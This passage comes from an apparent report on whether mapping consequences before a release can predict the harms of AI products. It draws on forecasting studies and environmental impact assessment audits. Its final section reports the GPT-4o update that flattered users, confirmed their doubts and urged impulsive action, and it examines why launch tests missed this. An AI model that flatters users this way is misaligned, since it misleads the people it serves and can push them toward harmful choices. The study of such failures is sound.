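The model then produces its map, with a date and a probability for each entry, and the testers save it unchanged. People who haven't seen the map use evidence from after the launch to list the harms that occurred. Others match the two lists under a strict rule written in advance. The testers then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm share. To see what the map added, they can remove harms that standard evaluations had already found.

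Generic entries would still earn undeserved credit, but scorers can measure how much by checking the same harms against the model's map for an unrelated product. Suppose a model's map for a hiring tool matches six of the eight harms the tool caused. Its map for a recipe app matches three of those eight, because both maps include data leaks, false information and overreliance. Only the other three matches show any insight into hiring. The scorers shouldn't know which map belongs to which product.

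Models have one advantage over people in a test like this, because an old model, unlike the engineers in the torpedo experiment, can't have learned how things turned out. But a model old enough for the test is much weaker than those a company would use now. A newer model could be tested only on recent launches, whose slower consequences may not have appeared yet.

None of these studies ran such a test, though RiskLens came closest in form. Tang and colleagues trained the ranking on data up to October 2024 and then applied it to 150 products from the following 20 months. GPT-4o judged which incident seemed more relevant to each product, and it preferred the ranking's match for 128 of them (85%). But nobody checked whether the products later caused similar harm.

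Schoenegger and colleagues checked models' forecasts against later events when they tested the pre-mortem instruction. However, they gave the models ready-made questions, and thinking of the questions is often the hard part of mapping a release. A company could avoid contamination by saving a current model's map on the day of each release and paying someone outside the product team to score it two years later.

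## How well did technology assessment foresee wider effects?

Since the 1970s, legislatures have paid for studies of what new technologies might lead to, and some of the early forecasts are now old enough to check. The US Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. The founding act, as quoted in Center for Study of Responsive Law's *What is the OTA?*, gave the office the main task of helping to identify the "existing and probable impacts" of technology. By the time Congress closed it in 1995, the office had produced about 750 assessments, papers and other materials, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Technology Assessment* (2007), and it employed about 200 people.

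France, Denmark, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and the European Parliament all set up counterparts to the US Office of Technology Assessment between 1983 and 1990. In the United States, part of the office's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Sargent, 2020) counts 16 technology assessments by the GAO between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the GAO opened a dedicated science and technology office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

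OTA's reports usually set out options for Congress and the likely effects of each, but gave few dates or probabilities. This makes their accuracy hard to measure, and nobody seems to have calculated how often they were right. Better evidence comes from researchers who collected old forecasts from any source and compared them with what happened.

### What people expected of the telephone

For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gathered what inventors, telephone managers, journalists and others had written between 1876 and 1940 about how the telephone would change society.

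Some early forecasts about the telephone were right. In 1878, when a telephone line usually joined two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to investors that wires from homes, shops and factories would meet at a central office, and that lines between cities would let people talk across the country. A year later William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee that Britain needed telephones less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Both men understood the device, but Preece saw it only as a substitute for messengers, who were already cheap. Pool concluded that the better forecasters combined technical knowledge with an analysis of the market.

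More distant effects were harder to predict, partly because some were contradictory. The telephone helped companies concentrate their offices in skyscrapers, since messages no longer had to be carried by hand, but it also helped families and factories move to the suburbs. A forecast of only one of these effects would have been half right, which supports UNDP's advice to keep contradictory entries on a futures wheel.

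Bell's success is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems, because the letter to investors was also a business plan, and Bell's company spent decades carrying it out. Prusak (2013), in *The Folly of Technological Solutionism*, describes the statements in Pool's book as both predictions and hopes. A company releasing an appeals tool can't make its forecast of insurers' reactions come true in the same way.

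### Predicting the machine and predicting its effects

Pool also contributed forecasts to a 1968 collection that the historian Jill Lepore reread half a century later. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes Lepore's conclusion that most of the expected machines had been invented, but most had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated in 1968". For instance, J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly expected people to send pictures and text and to operate computers from a distance, on almost the scale of the telephone, but added, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess".

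Lepore counted Pool among the more prescient contributors, but this is one historian's reading of one book, not a tally of which predictions came true. The studies that do keep a tally deal almost entirely with predictions about the machines themselves. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* defines technology forecasting as predicting things such as a technology's invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion. Under that definition, a forecast about the telephone could be right in every respect without mentioning its effect on suburbs.

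The best-known list of this kind appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who named 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

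About 45 of the 100 forecasts from 1967 passed. The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were below about 50%. Albright attributes the difference to computing power already rising and its cost falling in 1967, which let forecasters extend a trend.

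There is seldom a past trend from which to predict second-order consequences. On Freelancer, applicants whose cover letters fitted the job well had been more likely to get a callback. The cover-letter button broke that link, but a forecast that extended the earlier data would have assumed it still held.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, does not think they meant something weaker. They followed the list with 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds from five to one against to five to one on (a probability of 83%), so they must have put the main 100 higher still.

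### Which methods did best?

A larger set of scored forecasts comes from work the US Defense Department commissioned to compare forecasting methods. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that in the 2012 round, analysts extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than a random guess.

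Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of the forecasts in this project affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, forecasts from experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened, on time or not. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best for predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

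That would be encouraging for consequence maps, where whether matters more than when. But Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, found the opposite in a new sample. This study covered forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy, in 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the predicted interval, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins's team could check, 152 (35%) succeeded:

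| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% |
| Computer and other models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The experts did badly even at predicting whether something would happen. Leaving out a few extreme cases, 19 of the 58 events they predicted had occurred by the time of the study, compared with 52 of 78 predicted from quantitative trends. Two other methods had fewer than ten forecasts each.

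Expert opinion and scenarios are the methods most similar to a futures wheel. Their place at the bottom of the table seems to count against mapping, but it may have more to do with the particular reports than with the methods. All but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer. Success could also vary widely among reports that used the same method. For those based on quantitative trends, it ranged from 20% for a UN report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space.

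Expert opinion succeeded 16% of the time, less than the 21% Mullins estimates for an uninformed guess. Mullins nevertheless concludes that every method beat guessing, but the statistical test could show only whether a method was significantly worse. With about 60 forecasts, the experts' lower success rate could have been due to chance, but that doesn't show that they did better than guessing.

### Does accuracy fall with time?

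Mullins found that success rates did not decline with the length of the forecast. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those of 11 to 20 years, and 36% for longer ones. But the 30% rule allows a wider margin of error for longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast could come true in any of seven calendar years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could come true in any of 19.

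Mullins calculated the success rate for guessing by assuming that an event could fall anywhere in a span of 59 years. A guess would then succeed about 12% of the time at ten years (7 ÷ 59) and about 32% of the time at thirty (19 ÷ 59). The ten-year forecasters did much better than chance, while those who looked more than twenty years ahead did only a little better. Accuracy also fell as the horizon grew in the Defense Department studies. The consequences that matter in a release review often appear sooner, within months at Freelancer, so the long-range record may be too pessimistic a guide to them.

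Economic forecasts did worst in Mullins's sample, at 18%, compared with 37% for technology and 41% for population, which did best. The low score for economics may not mean that people's reactions are harder to predict than machines, since population depends on people too. Most of the economic forecasts also came from games and scenarios, and many were about totals such as GDP rather than the effects of an invention.

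The State of AI Report (2026) publishes about ten forecasts a year and grades them twelve months later. With partial hits counted as half, its forecasts scored 75% on what AI companies would build and sell, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. But geopolitics and investment had only four forecasts each, and the policy forecasts scored 67%, so this too is weak evidence that reactions are harder to predict.

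### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's 2018 study for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that we can learn little from this study or the earlier ones.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, and whether it came true depends on what counts as reliable. By contrast, anyone can check a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. But even a precise forecast is hard to score without the right records. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources used to check it disagreed substantially, and one had figures only for those aged 15 and over.

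In its entry on handwritten appeals, the insurance team predicted that the typical wait would double from 30 days to 60. That is precise enough, but it can be checked only if insurers record waits for handwritten appeals separately and share the figures. Before releasing the tool, the team could find out whether insurers do this and, if not, survey patients or choose a different sign to watch.

Few of the old forecasters stated how confident they were, so a hit rate of 50% could mean good judgement or gross overconfidence. There was also usually no baseline for how hard the forecasts were. A forecaster can get nearly everything right by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess comparisons in Fye's and Mullins's studies convincing, which is a reason to treat my 12% and 32% as an illustration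 of the scoring rule rather than a measure of skill.

 

Muehlhauser also found no sign that anyone connected with the best-known long-range studies had gone back to check them, so the forecasters had little reason to try to be accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts precise questions about politics and economics and scoring the answers. Their accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, though by less than other people's descriptions of the result had led Muehlhauser to expect. But a team drawing a consequence map also has to think of the questions, which Tetlock did for his experts.

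### Warnings that people overruled

Sometimes people foresaw a harm and nobody acted to prevent it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections of case studies about hazards to health and the environment. The first, from 2001, had 14 cases. In most of their cases, early warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Neither collection was a survey, so they can't be used to estimate the share of all harms that somebody had flagged. Nine chapters of the second volume deal with neglected health hazards, and a common theme is that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier.

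Leaded petrol is the clearest case of an overruled warning. At a 1925 meeting with American officials, many experts warned that it would damage people's health. An alcohol additive worked equally well and experts judged it cleaner, but the United States chose lead and the rest of the world followed. Most countries didn't phase it out until the end of the century or later. A consequence map drawn in 1925 could have added little to what the experts had already said.

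In the late 1960s and 1970s, builders in New England laid more than 700 miles of water pipe with a plastic lining made using the solvent PCE, which leached into the drinking water. Doctors had once treated hookworm with PCE, so its side effects were already in the medical literature, but the manufacturer, Johns-Manville, failed to recognise the warning signs. This case is closer to an untested harm, and a consequence map might have prompted somebody to check the pipes.

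The mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan involved both a failure to act on known harm and a failure to foresee harm. Officials traced the disease to a chemical factory's waste in 1956, but the government put industrial growth first, and the factory kept using the process that created the waste until 1968. Doctors also missed the harm to unborn children at first, because they agreed that methylmercury could not cross the placenta. A workshop of the best available experts would probably have missed it too.

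Most of these harms had short causal chains, in which a poison left a pipe or an exhaust and entered someone's body. Experts could predict the outcome from earlier poisonings. They did not need to guess how employers, insurers or competitors would respond, so these cases are better evidence that people can foresee direct harm than that they can foresee second-order consequences.

### Do disasters make foresight look too easy?

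Critics can object that the Agency made foresight look more common than it is by choosing cases where harm had occurred, since somebody can probably find an old warning after any disaster.

Starting from harms that occurred is the right way to calculate a hit rate, but the editors' choice of harms is a problem. They chose topics with advice from scientists for a book about early warnings, so they were unlikely to pick a harm that nobody had foreseen. If 100 products caused serious harm and somebody had warned about 30 of them, the true hit rate would be 30%, but a book about 20 of those 30 would show a warning in every case.

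The Agency's cases also count a warning from any expert anywhere. A release team has perhaps six people and an afternoon, so even a true hit rate for the whole scientific community would probably be an upper limit for one map. Even if unforeseen harms are common, the cases still show that warnings alone were not enough. People warned about lead in 1925, and the warnings did not stop its use.

### How many false alarms were false?

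The 2001 volume paid little attention to warnings that proved mistaken, as the Agency acknowledged. The second volume addresses this with a chapter based on *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the science policy literature and interviewed experts on regulation, and found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm.

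They accepted only four as real false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In each case, they concluded, a government had regulated as a precaution that later proved unnecessary. Most of the others were real risks, risks that remained uncertain, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. Unnecessary precautions could still do harm. The swine flu campaign caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health problems.

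All 88 cases had already been called false alarms, and that accusation held up in four of them, or about 5%. Because the 88 were not a sample of all warnings, the figure doesn't show how often warnings are false alarms. A mistaken warning that a government ignored couldn't count as one of the four, because it led to no regulation, but on a consequence map it would still be a predicted effect that never happened.

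Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to measure false alarms but also disputes the sorting, objecting that Hansen and colleagues used "questionable criteria" to label many highly uncertain risks as real. If 10 of the uncertain cases prove harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from 4 to 14. The Agency also collected its false alarms and neglected warnings in different ways and sampled neither at random, so its conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" by comparison is stronger than its evidence.

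A fairer count would start with warnings and follow each one to its outcome. Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a project to do this with more than 40 case studies of public warnings from 1947 to 1973. The project was to check, decades later, which warnings had been valid and whether the valid ones had anything in common. Choosing cases by the warning means that true and false alarms are selected by the same criterion. This method still leaves out warnings that never became public, such as a doubt an engineer raised in a meeting and then dropped.

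## How accurate are the predictions in environmental impact assessments?

An environmental impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects that the law requires before the government approves the project. These studies leave a more regular record than public warnings, which depend on somebody choosing to speak up. The practice began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in January 1970. Over the next decade American agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements, according to Paul Culhane's study in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022) reports that at least 180 countries now have a similar law. Impact assessments are probably the largest body of compulsory predictions about consequences that researchers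 have gone back to check.

### What the law asks for

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to projects that the US federal government builds, funds or approves. If a project would significantly affect the environment, the agency in charge must publish a statement of the likely effects and the feasible alternatives before deciding whether to go ahead. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) explains that the agency can then allow the project, reject it or attach conditions. The Act doesn't say which to choose, so an agency may approve a project even if its statement describes serious damage.

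For decades, regulations from the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required environmental impact statements to cover direct, indirect and cumulative effects. An *indirect effect* happens later or farther away than the project's immediate effects but is still reasonably foreseeable. A *cumulative effect* is the project's effect combined with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions. For example, a new highway might destroy a small part of a wetland, which is a direct effect. Shops built near the junction might destroy more of it, which is an indirect effect. The cumulative effect also includes whatever earlier roads destroyed.

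Most second-order consequences are indirect effects. Cumulative effects can be of any order, because harm can add up without a long causal chain. The AI-generated bug reports that overwhelmed curl's security team were a cumulative harm, since the team could have handled any one of them on its own.

Assessors can trace indirect effects with a *network diagram*, which looks like an impact tree without the probabilities. For example, arrows might lead from dredging a harbour to cloudier water, then to fewer fish, and then to lower earnings for fishing crews. Two arrows can also meet, as when dredging and a new sewage outlet harm the same fish.

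Few assessors seem to map causes and effects before choosing which impacts to study. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, including Brazil, British Columbia and Queensland. Only three described using a model of causes and effects to make that choice. The record of past assessments therefore shows how well specialists predict a project's effects, but provides little evidence on whether drawing a map helps them.

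### What the audits found

Culhane's team studied 29 US environmental impact statements for projects such as dams, highways, power stations and housing. They found 1,105 forecasts and checked the outcomes of 239, using agencies' records and 120 interviews with people who knew the projects.

Many forecasts were too vague to check easily. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, and only one of the 1,105 gave a numerical probability. For a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, officials wrote that the schools had "sufficient capacity" for the extra pupils. The local school then had about 300 pupils and had once enrolled almost 600, so the forecast would have been right whether the development brought no children or nearly 300.

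Culhane rated 65 of the 239 outcomes (27%) as close to the forecast. Another 64 fell within the range of forecasts that were too vague to be proved wrong. Only 15 clearly contradicted the forecast. Most of the others were larger or smaller than predicted, or too unclear to judge.

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects. They could check 488 of them and judged 383 to be accurate or nearly accurate, which is 78% of those checked. The share of all 865 could be anywhere from 44%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 88%, if every one was right. The main obstacles to checking were missing data, vague wording and effects that depended on time.

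It also matters whether assessors tend to make a project look better or worse than it turns out to be. R. Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian predictions found 33% accuracy where the impact was worse than predicted and 53% where it was not. Part of that gap is inevitable, because exactly correct predictions fall into the second group. In Culhane's sample, 25 impacts were smaller than forecast and only 10 were larger. But nine of those 25 were economic, and a smaller economic impact can mean that a promised benefit didn't arrive.

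### Which predictions went wrong?

One of the failed forecasts in Culhane's study depended on how other people would respond to the project. The economic case for deepening a shipping channel near Boston was that shipping companies would switch to fewer, larger tankers. After the US Army Corps of Engineers deepened the channel, the number of ships needing at least 30 feet of water fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25. The main customer for the large ships, a power station, closed at about the same time.

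The Corps did better with a reservoir in Ohio, where it correctly predicted that the water would separate into layers in summer and that the bottom layer would lose its oxygen. These effects also form a chain, but each one is physical or biological, and the problem is common in warm-water reservoirs.

These two cases suggest that people's reactions are harder to predict than nature's, but the wider results are less clear. Outcomes were close to the forecast for 36% of physical impacts, 33% of social ones, 24% of biological ones and 14% of economic ones. Economic forecasts may have been the least accurate because they depend on what companies and customers decide, or because agencies exaggerated the benefits of their own projects. Sorting the forecasts by order of consequence (first-order, second-order and so on) might have helped to separate these explanations, but Culhane didn't do this.

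Forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate group in the study, and none of them earned the top rating, so readers have reason to trust them less than an impact statement's other forecasts. Agencies may have been defending their projects, or people may argue most about effects that are hard to predict.

Assessments are also weak at predicting accidents. In the same Environment Canada volume, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee examined four energy projects where something had gone wrong. At an underground oil store in Louisiana, assessors expected any fire to be small and local. In 1978 a fire there killed a worker and burned for six days, and the accident released 72,000 barrels of oil. For the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, assessors estimated that a large loss of cooling water would expose the surrounding population to a total radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem. Estimates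 made after the 1979 accident averaged 1,900 person-rem, which is fairly close, but the assessors had not foreseen how complicated the accident would be.

The clearest missed second-order consequence involved the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Its assessors expected that spilled oil would kill plants, which it did in some places, but they didn't expect the clean-up to do harm. After one spill, the clean-up damaged the tundra at least as much as the oil did, because workers repeatedly trampled the soaked soil. Somebody could have foreseen this by adding one more ring to the consequence map and asking what people would do about a spill. But Hunsaker and Lee chose projects that had already had accidents, so their cases can't show how often assessors miss such effects.

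### How many effects did nobody predict?

The most useful figure for a release review is the hit rate, the share of actual impacts that were predicted. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because it covers only the predictions that were made and leaves out impacts nobody thought to predict.

Culhane's interviews revealed only three unpredicted impacts, one of which was harmful. In that case, dredging in the harbour at Tacoma, Washington, stirred up toxic sediment, but scientists discovered how toxic it was only after the agency had finished its statement. The agencies had also badly understated five impacts. The Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these, but the Corps had flatly denied it.

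Wood and colleagues found six unpredicted impacts across the 28 projects they studied. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, agrees that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely, though they often get its size wrong.

These results suggest a hit rate close to 100%, but an unpredicted effect appears in an audit only if somebody notices it on a site visit, finds it in a document or mentions it in an interview. *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* (Morrison-Saunders, 1996) compared the predictions for six projects in Western Australia with a fuller record of what had happened. Of the 75 recorded impacts, which included some benefits, assessors had predicted 57% accurately and 29% inaccurately. The other 14% were unexpected.

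| | Projects | What the auditors checked | Accurate | Unpredicted impacts per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culhane (US) | 29 | 239 outcomes | 27% close, 27% within a vague forecast | about 0.1 |
| Wood and colleagues (UK) | 28 | 488 predictions | 79% accurate or nearly so | about 0.2 |
| Morrison-Saunders (Western Australia) | 6 | 75 actual impacts | 57% | about 1.7 |

The Australian audit found roughly ten times as many unpredicted impacts per project as the other two. The effects of its projects may have been harder to predict, or Morrison-Saunders may have counted smaller ones, but it is at least as likely that the search was more systematic. The other two audits may therefore have missed many unpredicted impacts.

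The hit rate in Morrison-Saunders's figures is 86% if inaccurate predictions count as naming the impact, and 57% if they don't. A consequence map drawn in an afternoon would probably have a lower hit rate, since the assessors made 340 predictions for the six projects, or about 57 per project.

The number of false alarms is harder to measure. Of the 340 predictions, 38% had a corresponding impact, 44% did not, and there was no information on the remaining 18%. The 44% includes some predictions that nothing would happen, so it can't be read as the share of false alarms.

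### Why a high score can hide a serious miss

Morrison-Saunders warns that assessors could still score highly if they correctly predicted many small, temporary effects but missed one large, permanent one. Suppose they correctly predict 19 effects of noise, dust and traffic, each of which affects 100 people. They also predict that the drinking water will be safe, but it is polluted for 50,000 people. In this example, 95% of their predictions are correct, but those predictions cover less than 4% of the people affected.

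Federal housing officials wrote that there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a firing range next to a housing estate in Virginia. In April 1983, military police accidentally hit several houses and gardens there with a few dozen bullets. In Culhane's audit, this forecast counts as one error out of 239 forecasts and has the same weight as a wrong forecast about shipping.

Most assessment systems try to deal with this by asking which impacts are *significant*, meaning roughly that they would cause substantial change. Singh and colleagues found that assessors relied on professional judgement for most or all of these decisions in all 68 statements. In 69% of the statements, the assessors didn't clearly explain how they had defined significance.

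In about thirteen of the statements, assessors rated the significance of impacts both before and after *mitigation*, the measures a developer promises in order to reduce harm. They listed 447 significant impacts that had mitigation measures and judged that only 22 would still be significant with those measures in place. Some of the measures would probably work, but Singh and colleagues found no statement in which assessors evaluated both how effective the measures were and how uncertain that effectiveness was.

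Assessors can also miss a large effect by looking at too short a period. Singh and colleagues looked at nine mining projects that risked leaking acidic water. These leaks can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but most of the assessors looked no more than four years past closure. Only one used a period in line with the scientific evidence. A product team makes the same mistake if it maps how a chatbot affects users in their first month but not what they can still do without it after five years.

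Singh and colleagues judged the reasoning in the statements but did not check whether the predictions came true. The three audits that did are all more than 25 years old, so they can't show whether better data and computer models have since made predictions more accurate.

### Can an assessment help if its predictions are wrong?

One of the Western Australian projects was a dam seven metres high on a seasonal brook. Lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to breed, would need to get past it, and the assessors predicted that they would travel around it over land. The prediction was wrong, because the shape of the wall and the surrounding ground stopped them. But it had led the managers to watch the lampreys, so they saw the problem and smoothed the sharp corners, filled the cracks and added a mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that these changes worked.

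Morrison-Saunders found the same pattern across the six projects. Managers carried out 92% of the 284 protective measures recorded, nearly all of which dated from before construction. Of the 31 impacts that needed a response, 28 got one, and 18 of those 28 were unexpected or had been inaccurately predicted. Culhane likewise found that American agencies generally kept their mitigation promises.

Morrison-Saunders credits protective measures with preventing the predicted impact for about a third of the 150 predictions that had no corresponding impact.

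But none of this shows what the developers would have done without an assessment. One of Morrison-Saunders's successes is a mineral-processing plant whose first stage smelled bad because its pollution controls worked poorly. When the owners proposed a second stage, they promised better equipment for both, and the smell largely went away. The second stage's assessment may have prompted the better equipment, or the owners may have learned from the first stage, which had also been assessed.

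Assessments rarely stop a project. In the sample Singh and colleagues used, governments had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, and were still considering the rest. The rejection rate understates the effect of assessments if developers drop or redesign their worst plans before submitting them. The low rate could also mean that officials approve almost any project once the paperwork is complete.

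Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) lean towards the second view in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*. They argue that nobody has shown that assessments are worth their cost, and that decision-makers use them selectively to support what they already wanted. The documents are also too long to read. American statements average about 700 pages, and British ones for offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 by 2013. Bond and colleagues want a shorter assessment rather than none. They describe their article as a thought piece shaped by experience and probably by bias.

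There is stronger evidence that environmental impact assessments make developers plan, monitor and carry out protective measures than that they change which projects go ahead. Consequence maps may therefore be more useful for deciding what to monitor after an AI system is released than for stopping a bad release.

### The United States narrows the duty

On 29 May 2025 the US Supreme Court decided how far down a chain of consequences an agency must look. The case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin towards refineries on the Gulf Coast. Companies would then drill and refine more oil. The federal board that approves railways had published an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court ruled that the board had not sufficiently considered the effects of the extra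 drilling and refining.

All eight justices who took part sided with the board. Writing for five of them, Justice Kavanaugh held that an agency need not study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the one it is approving, and that courts must give agencies wide freedom to decide how far to trace a project's effects. The other three justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, agreed on narrower grounds: the board could not legally reject the railway over harm caused by the oil it carried, so it didn't have to study that harm.

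The decision doesn't exclude every distant effect. Kranz and Perls point out that the statement may still have to cover pollution that flows many miles down a river and harms fish. The distinction depends on whether a separate project, usually started by someone else, comes between the original project and the harm.

There was little doubt that the increase in oil production was foreseeable, since the lower court called it the railway's "undisputed purpose". An AI company that adopted the same rule could leave out many of the consequences that standard evaluation also misses. The team releasing the insurance-appeals tool could study errors in the letters and ignore the possibility that insurers would automate their replies, even if everyone at the company expected it.

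Supporters of the ruling want agencies to spend less time on effects they can't control. *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) quotes Kavanaugh's description of NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" and predicts that the decision will reduce the burden on projects such as pipelines and power lines. According to SCOTUSblog, Kavanaugh also argued that courts had delayed or blocked many projects and frightened agencies into writing ever longer impact statements.

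Kranz and Perls worry that nobody will study the full effects of a project. The Court suggested that other agencies would review the drilling and refining, but Kranz and Perls note that the Court gave no evidence for this, and that Congress or the agencies may exempt more projects from review. They add that an agency could split one large project into small ones so that each looks harmless, and that shorter reviews with less public comment could lead to more lawsuits and longer delays.

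The Council on Environmental Quality has also removed the central regulations, through an interim rule published in February 2025 and made final in January 2026. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council gives the legal reason that President Trump had revoked the 1977 presidential order it relied on for its power to bind other agencies. NEPA still applies, and each agency now follows its own procedures. Supporters told the Council that agencies could fit these procedures to their own work and finish reviews faster. The Wildlife Society's *NEPA Rule Sidesteps Congress and Public Input* (2026) raises concerns about keeping the process consistent, fair and transparent.

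Assessments may be weakest on cumulative effects. The Council's regulations had required agencies to consider some of these effects for most of the time since 1978, but in its 2025 guidance the Council told agencies to avoid the concept when rewriting their procedures. Other countries still have such requirements, and Nelson and Shirley found provisions on cumulative effects in 113 national laws.

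### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Predictions about an AI product are harder to check than predictions about a dam. A dam stays in one valley, so an auditor knows where to look for its effects, but an AI product can affect people anywhere, including people who have never heard of it. A dam also changes little once it is finished, whereas a developer may replace the model behind an AI product several times in a year. The product described in the predictions may therefore no longer exist by the time anyone checks them.

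Auditors also need a *baseline*, a record of conditions before the project. Culhane wanted at least two measurements from before each project and two from after, but could get adequate numbers of any kind for only 53% of the outcomes. Baselines for AI products are sometimes better. Freelancer had stored huge numbers of cover letters and employers' responses from before it launched its button. But even an excellent baseline couldn't fully separate the button's effect from GPT-4's. The closure of the power station near Boston caused a similar problem for the shipping forecast, though the auditors could easily identify the cause in that case.

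The two cases differ most in monitoring. The operators of Three Mile Island had to measure radiation and test samples of air, milk and fish as a condition of their licence, so records already existed when the accident happened. The company behind the appeals tool can monitor its own letters, but it has no right to see how long insurers take to answer patients who don't use the tool.

AI developers can usually change their product faster than dam builders can. The managers of the Australian dam had to alter a wall of earth and concrete to help the lampreys. A software company could limit the number of appeals within a day, but it would first have to notice that patients elsewhere were waiting longer.

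## Would a consequence map have caught the harms of recent AI releases?

Auditors can check an environmental impact statement because its predictions are public. AI developers seldom publish the effects they expect from a release, but for a few systems the developer, a regulator or a team of journalists has reconstructed what people tested and feared beforehand. The fullest accounts cover a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, an image editor that people used to undress strangers in photos, and a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam dropped after a trial run.

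A map should get credit only for entries the team could have written from what it knew at the time. A warning that somebody recorded before the release is better evidence than one they remembered afterwards.

### The update that users liked

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI rolled out an update meant to improve the model's personality. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this approval-seeking *sycophancy*. After two days of watching how people used the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

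OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Offline tests covered maths, coding, conversation and personality, and safety tests could block a launch. The safety tests mostly covered malicious users, but also the model's answers to questions about subjects such as suicide. Staff experts spent many hours talking to the model. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product by measures such as how often people click thumbs-up.

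The offline tests generally looked good and the users in the trial seemed to like the model, but some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's unease outweighed the good results, and it launched the update.

OpenAI did not need a consequence map to identify the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But no launch test measured sycophancy, so this was mainly an untested harm. It was also partly overruled, since the company set aside its testers' doubts, though those doubts were mostly about tone and style, and by OpenAI's account the hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy.

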